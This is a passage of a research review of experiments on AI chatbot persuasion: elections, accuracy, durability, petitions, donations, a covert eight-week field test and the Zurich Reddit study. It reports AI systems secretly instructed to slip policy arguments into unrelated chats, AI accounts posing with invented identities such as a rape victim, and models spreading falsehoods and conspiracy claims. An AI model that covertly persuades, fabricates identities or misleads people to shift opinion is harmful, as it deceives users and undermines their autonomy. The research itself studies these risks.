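| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude is the most persuasive and Grok the least. Grok's last place looks fairly secure, since it trailed Claude by 6 points on the minimum wage, about three times the standard error of the difference. Claude's lead over GPT-5 on that issue was only 2 points, which could be chance. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 did better than Claude overall, so a ranking of models depends partly on how well each one responds to a particular prompt.

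An earlier experiment in the same project, from August 2025, directly compared a chatbot with advertising, which the election experiments did not do. Participants randomly assigned to a chatbot became 20.3 percentage points more likely to support the tuition policy, compared with 13.5 points for those who watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. However, the conversations took longer than the video.

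The facts prompt made GPT-5 less persuasive, possibly because it displaced a strategy that was working. Chen and colleagues had an AI model identify strategies in the transcripts and rate how strongly each conversation featured them. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those in which the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, were much more persuasive. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 suggested actions unusually often.

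But a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative when the person already seems to agree, so the suggestion could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause. The weak result for sources and numbers has a similar problem, because a chatbot may cite more evidence to people who keep objecting. That result also comes from a rating of how prominent the evidence was, not a count of claims. The randomised comparison of prompts is more reliable, and it suggests that telling a model to use facts can help or hurt depending on the model. Only two issues were tested, so the effect may also depend on the subject.

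### The cost in accuracy

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. An AI system with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims passed, but there were large differences:

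- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made 62% accurate claims with the facts prompt and 78% with the others.
- GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
- The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

A model told to produce a lot of evidence may run out of reliable information and start guessing. When prompted this way, GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise.

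The researchers also estimated what would happen if an operator combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Opinion would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who started out opposed. A conversation would contain 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one, and about three times as many accurate ones.

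Newer models may have escaped much of this trade-off. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the same facts prompt and, using the same fact-checking method, rated 95.7% of its claims accurate (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Opinions moved by 12.6 points among people who saw no disclosure about the chatbot, though the researchers had chosen issues on which people had proved persuadable.

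Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that GPT-5.6 Terra made 2.9 times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 experiments. However, that average covers all eight prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra made about 8 claims per conversation, far fewer than GPT-4o made with the facts prompt, partly because the conversations were shorter. Making fewer claims could therefore explain some of the improvement in accuracy. It is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 62% to 96%, since GPT-4o was only 78% accurate when it made fewer than 10 claims.

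Accuracy ratings also don't measure what a chatbot leaves out, so the tram chatbot would score 100% even if it never mentioned the tax rise. David Rand, who worked on the 2025 experiments, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

### Whether falsehood itself persuades

False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason the less accurate models were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign, across all their conditions, that false claims added to persuasion once they had accounted for the total number of claims. When they told one large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it was 0.73 points *less* persuasive than with the ordinary facts prompt, a difference that could be chance.

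The fabrication test was weaker than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra false claim in every 40. Such a small change was unlikely to affect persuasion much, however people respond to false claims.

False claims don't seem to put people off. In the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

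Being free to lie adds more to a chatbot's persuasiveness when the truth doesn't support its side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. When the model was free to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against one. In a separate experiment, they told it to use only accurate arguments, and it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

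Conversations in both experiments contained about 12 relevant factual claims, so the number of claims can't explain the drop. When the model argued for a conspiracy theory, the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The model probably had fewer convincing things to say, although the instruction could also have made it argue less forcefully.

These results fit together if a false claim is about as persuasive as a true one. A chatbot arguing about a tram or a minimum wage can find plenty of true claims for either side, so it gains little by lying, but a chatbot arguing that the moon landings were fake has few true claims to use. Truth may also have some advantage of its own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders succeeded more often when they argued for true answers than for false ones, though for the AI persuaders alone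 this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Who could build a persuasive system

Anyone who can write a prompt can get most of the persuasive power of a commercial model. Safeguards did little to prevent this in ordinary politics. Chen and colleagues report only one conversation in their second experiment in which a model, Claude, declined to take a side. Developers can make models refuse more, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. But people can remove these refusals from open models, as Dalmiere and colleagues did.

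Training a reward model costs more, mostly because of the data. Paying participants £12 an hour for 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, which a national campaign or a government could easily afford. Each reply would also cost at least 12 times as much to generate, raising the cost of a conversation from the 2 pence assumed earlier to at least 24 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use this method to get around the safeguards on commercial models. The small model they improved can run on a laptop, but it relied on a reward model to choose its replies, and that reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI could cut off a customer it caught using the service this way. Someone could try using an open model to choose the replies instead, but these experiments did not test how well that works.

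Opinion data may be the hardest part to get. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that worked on these experiments, does not share most of the 2026 transcripts, partly because other people could use them to train persuasive models. Developers might be able to use simulated listeners instead. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) train a model against an AI playing the person to be persuaded, and reward the model at each turn according to how the simulated person's beliefs change.

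A model could learn to persuade simulated people without getting better at persuading real ones. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that ordinary models told to play a listener did not change their beliefs the way people do. A purpose-built simulator scored 81 for human-likeness, compared with 64 for the ordinary models and 80 for a human reference. If simulators like this prove good enough for training, developers might need far fewer paid participants.

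The large AI companies have the biggest advantage, because they control post-training and already have millions of users. They would still need a way to measure whether users changed their minds, which ordinary chats rarely provide. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models. The researchers also see a possible benefit for small charities and local activists, who could afford a skilled advocate for the first time. That seems plausible for a group that only needs a good prompt, but its richer opponents could use the same prompt and pay for many more conversations.

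## Whether the effects last and lead to action

Most experiments so far measured people's opinions within minutes of a conversation. An election campaign needs a new opinion to last until polling day and affect what the person does. Follow-up surveys suggest that more than half of the effect on political opinions usually disappears within about a month, and most of the rest within a year. Chatbots can also get people to sign petitions and give to charity, but the prompts that change opinions most are not the ones that produce the most signatures.

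### How much of the effect remains

In three projects, researchers recontacted people who had discussed politics with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues did so a month after the first of their 2025 experiments on UK political issues, and Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) more than a month after the US election experiment in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues also recontacted participants in their contests between AI and human persuaders.

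| Persuader and subject | Time since the conversation | Effect straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on UK political issues | 1 month | About 9 points | 36% to 42% |
| Chatbots for Harris or Trump | Over 1 month | 2 to 3 points | About a third |
| AI on UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (14%) |
| Humans on the same policies | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (5%), possibly none |

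Opinions may slip back quickly at first and then more slowly, though the projects used different models and issues. After a median of ten months, 14% of AI's effect was left, whereas practically nothing would have been left if 40% of the remaining effect had survived each month.

Timing could matter a lot to a campaign. Suppose a chatbot moves a resident's support for the tram from 48 to 54, and the resident will vote yes if their support is above 50 on the day of the vote. If the vote is a month away and 40% of the shift remains, their support will be 50.4 and they will vote yes. If it is ten months away and 14% remains, their support will be 48.8 and they will vote no.

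AI's lead over human persuaders also shrank, from 5.6 points to 1.5 (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4), but AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages may leave people little time to think of counterarguments, and opinions that people change without much thought tend to change back.

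Other follow-ups gave mixed results:

- Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later, or about 60%.
- Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, followed 554 people in the UK for two weeks. The effects were weaker than in their immediate tests and fell just short of statistical significance.
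- OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that spoken conversations had an effect of only 0.8% on hypothetical party preferences a week later.

Costello and colleagues' conversations about conspiracy theories are an exception, since belief was still down by about as much two months later. This may be because few people spend the following weeks hearing new arguments that the moon landings were faked, whereas someone who changes their mind about immigration will soon hear the other side again.

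The effects of talking to a chatbot can last for weeks, but so can those of watching a video. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of discussing immigration with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and watching a video of a human advocate. When 3,412 people answered a second survey five weeks later, both the chatbot and the video still had an effect, with no detectable difference between them.

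### What a lasting effect rules out

Survey answers given right after a conversation could look like persuasion even when nobody has changed their mind. A participant who has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot that argued for a tram can probably guess what the researchers expect, and may rate the tram higher to be helpful. Another may click through the survey without reading.

When participants answer the same question months later, they haven't just talked to the chatbot, and many will have forgotten which side it took. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore argue that politeness and inattention can't easily explain effects that last this long. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained. The 11 points that disappeared could have been real persuasion that wore off, polite answers, or some of each, and the follow-up results don't show which.

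The figure of a third from the US election is less secure. Lin and colleagues looked at how far each person had moved straight after the conversation and estimated how much of that movement remained at the follow-up, instead of comparing the randomly assigned groups. Their estimate was 34% (95% interval 23% to 44%). They chose this method because a faded effect is hard to detect. In their simulations, this method detected a lasting effect 85% of the time, compared with 41% for comparing the groups.

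But the method loses some of the protection of random assignment. A voter who means to answer 50 might put the slider at 40 by mistake, then answer 50 both after the conversation and a month later. The analysis would count this as ten points of persuasion, all of which lasted. Lin and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, which should reduce the problem but not remove it. Their simulations assume that only the conversation changes people's answers between the first two ratings. When they did compare the groups, 26% of the effect remained, but this could have been chance. A quarter to a third is a reasonable estimate of how much of the effect lasts, but it is more uncertain than the interval implies.

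### What attrition can hide

Some participants never answer the follow-up, a problem called attrition. If they have gone back to their old opinions, the effect will seem to last better than it did. About 16% of Lin and colleagues' participants did not return. If all of them had reverted, the share of the effect that lasted would fall from 34% to 25%.

Attrition, like dropout during an experiment, distorts the results more when it differs between groups. If the tram chatbot annoyed some residents and they ignored the second invitation, the tram group would look more favourable to the tram than the control group even if nobody had changed their mind.

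In the 2026 follow-up, 2,782 of about 4,050 people answered again. People who had talked to AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human. AI's lead held when Hackenburg and colleagues gave extra weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out, and when they made pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers. The 1.9-point effect is less certain than AI's lead, since its interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The researchers also had not registered the follow-up in advance.

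### Signing a petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could get people to act as well as agree. Their two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, involved 14,779 UK adults. They randomly assigned each person a real petition on a subject like nuclear war, facial recognition or the treatment of mother pigs. A chatbot then spent about seven minutes trying to persuade them to sign it, with instructions not to reveal that aim. The control group chatted about topics such as recycling.

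To sign, people had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and press a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. The chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The experiments used different prompts and partly different models and petitions, so the larger effect in the second does not show that chatbots improved in the six months between them.

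#### Opinions and signatures

The researchers also measured how far people's support for the petitions changed. In the first experiment, they compared 15 combinations of model and prompt. The combinations that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures (a correlation of 0.05). In the second experiment, they compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18, which could easily be due to chance.

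These correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. The correlations are also imprecise because there were only 15 versions to compare. A true correlation of about 0.5 in either direction would be compatible with the result.

The evidence from the prompts is stronger, because the researchers assigned them at random. In the first experiment, a prompt to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts, but the two produced about the same number of extra signatures. In the second, the facts prompt was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures:

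| Strategy | Rise in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan to act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Even the facts prompt worked well, and the eight strategies differed much less in their effect on signatures than in their effect on opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty in using AI this way may be getting people to talk to it, rather than finding the right technique.

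Bashardoust and colleagues found a similar gap between people's views and their willingness to act. In their first UK experiment, a role-play that put people in a refugee's position raised their willingness to support refugees by 9.7 points but did not clearly change how they saw refugees. Correcting misconceptions with facts had no clear effect on either. In Kenya, however, the factual conversations increased willingness to help. All of these outcomes are participants' answers to questions, so they don't show whether anyone acted.

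### Converting opponents and mobilising supporters

One reason for the split may be that the people whose opinions can change most are often not the people who can most easily be moved to act. Suppose Denise thinks the tram is a waste of money. A chatbot with good figures might raise her support from 30 to 45 out of 100, a large change, but she would still have no reason to sign a petition for it. Graham's support is already at 90, and he just hasn't got round to signing. More figures will hardly change his opinion, but he might sign if the chatbot asks when he could do it and suggests doing it now.

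The petition experiments fit this explanation. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions had been too close to the top of the scale to rise, and concluded that this did not explain the difference. However, they had not planned this analysis in advance.

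Lin and colleagues found something similar in the US election. The chatbots changed the preferences of the opposing candidate's supporters most, but they raised the stated likelihood of voting among their own candidate's supporters, by 2.4 points for Harris and 2.6 for Trump. Instructing the chatbots to discourage the other side from voting had no detectable effect. In Canada, neither chatbot clearly raised the likelihood of voting among its own side's supporters overall, and in Poland only one did. The typical supporter had already said they were certain, or almost certain, to vote, which left little room for an increase.

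An experiment that measures only opinions could therefore miss much of what a chatbot does for a campaign. It could also make a facts-heavy chatbot look like the best choice for a campaign that mainly needs to get its own supporters to vote.

### Giving money to charity

In their last experiment comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

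Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1). More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more.

Claude had instructions to explain what an individual donation achieves, such as what a given sum pays for. The facts prompt in the petition experiments instead supplied evidence about the issue. Someone may already agree that child poverty is terrible and still doubt that their 50 pence will help. But the donation experiment tested only this strategy, so it can't show whether facts about what a donation achieves were why Claude did better.

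About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new donation. Claude's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0 pence, so a lead close to the original one is unlikely.

If a chatbot persuades someone to donate to a charity, the charity keeps that donation even after the effect fades. An effect that lasts ten minutes is therefore enough if the person can donate, or sign something, within those ten minutes. The effect usually has to last longer to change a vote, because the person has to wait for a fixed date.

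### From a signature to a vote

The petition and donation experiments show that AI persuasion can change what people do as well as the opinions they report in surveys. People gave their real names to campaigning organisations and gave up real money. The effects are therefore harder to dismiss as polite answers, though some people may still have signed or donated because they felt the researchers wanted them to.

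The actions were also very easy. Signing took about a minute on a device people were already using, and the donations came out of a bonus they had just received. Voting, by contrast, may mean queuing after work, weeks after the conversation and after hearing from the other side.

The effects also seem to shrink when people have to work harder. In the first petition experiment, people could click the screen up to 100 times to earn 3 pence a click for the organisation. The chatbot added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. Clicks and signatures are too different for a strict comparison, but the results give little reason to expect turnout to rise as much as signing did, by 12.8 points.

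The researchers also paid everyone to take part. Without payment, the supporters least likely to vote may be the least willing to spend seven minutes talking about politics.

Chatbots might have the most influence on steps towards voting that people can take during the conversation, such as registering or applying for a postal vote. These experiments did not test that, nor did they check whether anyone voted. In the United States, researchers could check official records instead of asking people, since the records show who voted, though not for whom. A study could randomly assign a campaign's supporters to a chatbot a few days before an election and then look up whether they voted.

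## Field experiments on AI persuasion in ordinary use

A chatbot can't change people's minds about a subject they never discuss with it. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* applies this distinction to AI and points out that survey experiments mostly measure the second step, because researchers pay people to have the conversation.

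Velez and colleagues built an AI assistant, had thousands of voters use it for everyday tasks, and secretly instructed it to argue with some of them about universal basic income. Eight weeks of this had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations. It normally ran on DeepSeek V3.2, but users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5 and import their preferences from another assistant. For the first four weeks, participants earned money for using it on tasks such as planning trips, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

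In August 2026, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups:

- In the stealth group (1,422 people), the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of basic income.
- In the control group (1,106 people), the assistant had no such instruction.
- The open-conversation group (632 people) used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. Then, during the final survey, a chatbot openly argued against their view.

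The hidden instruction was to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against basic income. The assistant could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. For example, someone who asked how to budget after losing shifts at work might get ordinary advice, followed by a remark that a basic income would make such losses easier to absorb.

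The researchers chose basic income partly because an assistant would have many chances to bring it up. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.04% for abortion. AI companies might also want to promote basic income, since a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
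|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 0.034 SD (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The comparison is a fair one, because both effects come from the same sample and the same questions.

The 0.034 SD effect is statistically significant only because the researchers had decided in advance to test for movement in one direction. Its confidence interval just reaches zero, and seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no sign of one building up. The hidden arguments probably had a very small effect, and may have had none.

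### Why the hidden arguments did so little

After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for users in all three groups. That raised the share to 60% by the end of the experiment, but basic income still came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

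Some of those mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, the whole average effect must have come from that 51%, so the effect among them was:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.14. If the rarity of conversations about the tram were the only problem, the result should have been close to 0.36. The earlier calculation for the tram town's everyday assistant also assumed that each of these conversations would have the full effect seen in a survey experiment, which greatly overstated the effect of brief hidden remarks.

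Exposure therefore accounts for about a factor of two in the tenfold gap, which leaves a factor of about five to explain. The most likely reason is that the messages were short and had little to do with what the user had asked for. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. A user who wants help with a budget also has little reason to think hard about a remark on national policy, or to raise an objection that the assistant could answer.

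Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before they answered, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. But these people had chosen to talk about money or work that day, so they were not a random sample, and the estimate is imprecise.

The models were able to persuade people. In a separate survey experiment, one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. Hiding the instruction doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since the researchers' social media test also used a hidden instruction and found an effect of 0.17 SD. In that test, however, they had told participants to discuss the subject.

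More frequent remarks might not have made the assistant much more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the assistant would find an opening for a persuasive remark. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. Opinions changed by about the same amount in both groups, but the effects were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

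### What users noticed

People in the stealth group were somewhat more likely to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend or keep using it (0.11 SD each). The hidden instruction seems to have changed people's views of the assistant more than their views of basic income.

Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial drawback that could deter a company from secretly persuading its users. The drawback looks fairly small. Each of these shifts was less than 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and the stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The drawback might have been larger without the payments of $4 for each week of regular use, because some of the people who said they would rather stop might have stopped.

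A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably face worse consequences, because users would be more likely to notice. People rated the openly persuasive chatbot as much more likely to be trying to persuade them than one that talked about autumn, a difference of 1.55 standard deviations. Being noticed can also make a chatbot less persuasive, since *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased.

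### What a determined company could do differently

The experiment tested one cautious method, in which the assistant made its case in a sentence or two and then dropped the subject. A company could also use post-training to make its model more persuasive, or have the assistant favour certain sources in web searches. The company would have years to earn its users' trust instead of four weeks, and it would not warn them about persuasive content.

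Other features of the experiment made persuasion easier than it would normally be. The payments kept people talking, and the researchers changed the platform to encourage conversations about economic topics. A company trying to change views on abortion would have far fewer chances to raise the subject, and people's opinions would be much firmer.

The result is good evidence that a company could not greatly shift opinion on one issue by quietly adding a paragraph to its system prompt. It is less informative about an assistant that slants its answers to direct political questions, because that assistant would not have to wait for a chance to bring up the issue. People seem to ask such questions rarely, but someone who asks one wants an answer and may read it carefully.

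Even a small effect could matter if an assistant had enough users. If 10 million voters used it and the estimate of one percentage point were right, 100,000 votes would change. But the true effect could easily be zero. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small, and nobody knows whether any effect lasted.

### What it costs to start a conversation

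A company with a popular assistant already has its users' attention, whereas a campaign has to buy it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* estimates the price by combining survey experiments on immigration with small trials of ways to recruit people:

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Estimated cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Facebook's parent company, Meta, inviting people to chat | $3.68 per conversation | $74 |
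| The same, with $1 for chatting | $2.64 per conversation | $53 |
| A paid survey panel | $2.39 per conversation | $48 |
| Video advertisements on YouTube | $0.05 per view | $100 |

In the survey experiment, a chatbot and a video each raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points when measured a month later. The researchers treated this as 5 votes per 100 conversations, so at $3.68 per conversation, each vote would cost about $74 ($3.68/0.05).

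The researchers assumed that only 1% of the video's effect would survive in real life, because people in a survey have to watch it, whereas people on YouTube may look away. That was the lowest estimate from 12 experts. The median estimate was 14%, which would bring the cost of the video down to about $7 per vote. But the calculation assumes that the chatbot would keep its full effect outside the survey. The researchers acknowledge both assumptions. Together they make the chatbot look much better than it probably is, so the table is not a good reason for a campaign to conclude that chatbots are cheaper.

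The recruitment figures are more useful because they come from real advertisements. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer of $1, only 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Even with a 5-point effect on each of them, the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement would be about 0.04 percentage points. The researchers estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would win about 57,000 votes. The survey panel was the cheapest method, but it had only about 110,000 active American users, enough to win 5,500 votes.

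Cheaper AI would hardly change these costs. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, and nearly all of the remaining $3.63 in the first row was spent on getting someone to start one. A campaign would gain much more from giving people a reason to talk to its chatbot, such as help with registering to vote.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike Velez and colleagues' consenting participants, did not know they were in a study. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion there and invite others to challenge it, and they can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view.

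*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes how the system worked:

1. The system randomly assigned each suitable new post to one of three kinds of reply.
2. For a generic reply, the AI saw only the post. For a personalised reply, it also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.
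3. The AI wrote 16 possible replies, and a model acting as judge picked one through a knockout tournament.
4. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

Personalised AI replies earned deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those from the fine-tuned model 9%. Human replies earned them 3% of the time, so the researchers reported that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people.

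That comparison is weak. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, but they didn't randomly assign posts to AI or human replies. The human figure covers anyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote only a sentence, whereas the AI posted the best of 16 attempts. The researchers also compared the AI with individual users, and its personalised replies did better than 98% of the forum's experts. That result is more impressive, but the experts chose which posts to answer and may have chosen harder ones.

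The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted. If people were more likely to delete their posts when the replies left them unconvinced, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. In the extreme case where none of the deleted posts had led to a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall from about 15% to about 7%, though the human rate might fall too.

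People also award deltas publicly, on a forum where they have asked to be challenged. Nobody measured the posters' opinions beforehand or a month later. The random assignment does support a comparison between personalised and generic replies, which earned deltas at almost the same rate. This fits the larger experiments in which simple personal data added little, but with only 478 posts across three groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

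#### Invented identities

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the AI accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released. The AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 43% of them and appealed to invented personal experience in 65%.

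Users may therefore have awarded some of the deltas for invented life stories rather than good arguments. The released comments are not labelled by model or kind of reply, so outsiders can't check whether one kind relied more on false identities than another.

#### Why people condemned it

The researchers had not asked for anyone's consent, and the forum's rules banned AI comments. They told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users in April 2025. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Others worried that members would stop trusting that they were arguing with people.

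In their defence, the researchers said that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. But the members had asked to hear from other people, and the forum's rules were meant to guarantee that they would. The Washington Post (2025) reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants and follow the platform's rules. Retraction Watch reports that they did not follow the committee's recommendations, and that the lead researcher received a formal warning.

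Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers apologised and said they would neither publish the results nor use the data again (Research Live, *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Their short summary, written while the experiment was still running, is therefore likely to remain their only account of the results.

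Research without consent is sometimes acceptable. An interview in Horizons' *Point of view* lists conditions for it, including that the risk is low, that no other method could answer the question, and that researchers tell participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Researchers who study a community also need permission from those who run it, and the Zurich team never sought it.

The claim that no other method would work is also doubtful. Velez and colleagues told people that they might see persuasive content, without revealing its topic, and still measured its effect. The Zurich researchers could have recruited volunteers for a debating forum and told them that some replies might come from AI. The warning might have made people more suspicious and the AI less persuasive, but the researchers could still have compared the AI with humans on randomly assigned posts and published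 what they found.

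## Reports of AI persuasion in elections and influence operations

The Zurich researchers recorded how people responded to their AI accounts. Campaigns and companies rarely publish comparable data, so most evidence about AI persuasion in real elections comes from journalists, AI developers and the firms that sell campaign tools. Their reports can show use (somebody deployed a chatbot), reach (voters talked to it) or effect (some of those voters changed their minds or voted because of it). For the US midterm elections of November 2026, there is good evidence of use, some evidence of reach and hardly any evidence of effect.

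### Campaigns that text voters

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns were trying AI chatbots to text voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, used them despite being "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations in a day, record what people care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

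In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the Republican strategist Eric Wilson says that a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message. Convos, which sells these chatbots, encourages its clients to do so even where the law doesn't require it, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*.

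Some of the most detailed figures come from Wisconsin's April 2026 state Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used a Convos chatbot to text people it had identified as undecided. The group told reporters that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). About 0.9% of recipients replied, the same as the share of Facebook users who started chatting when researchers offered them $1.

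Taylor won easily, but might have won by just as much without the chatbot. The chatbot would have won Taylor about 500 votes if its conversations were as effective as those in the survey experiment on immigration, which researchers estimated would gain 5 votes per 100 conversations.

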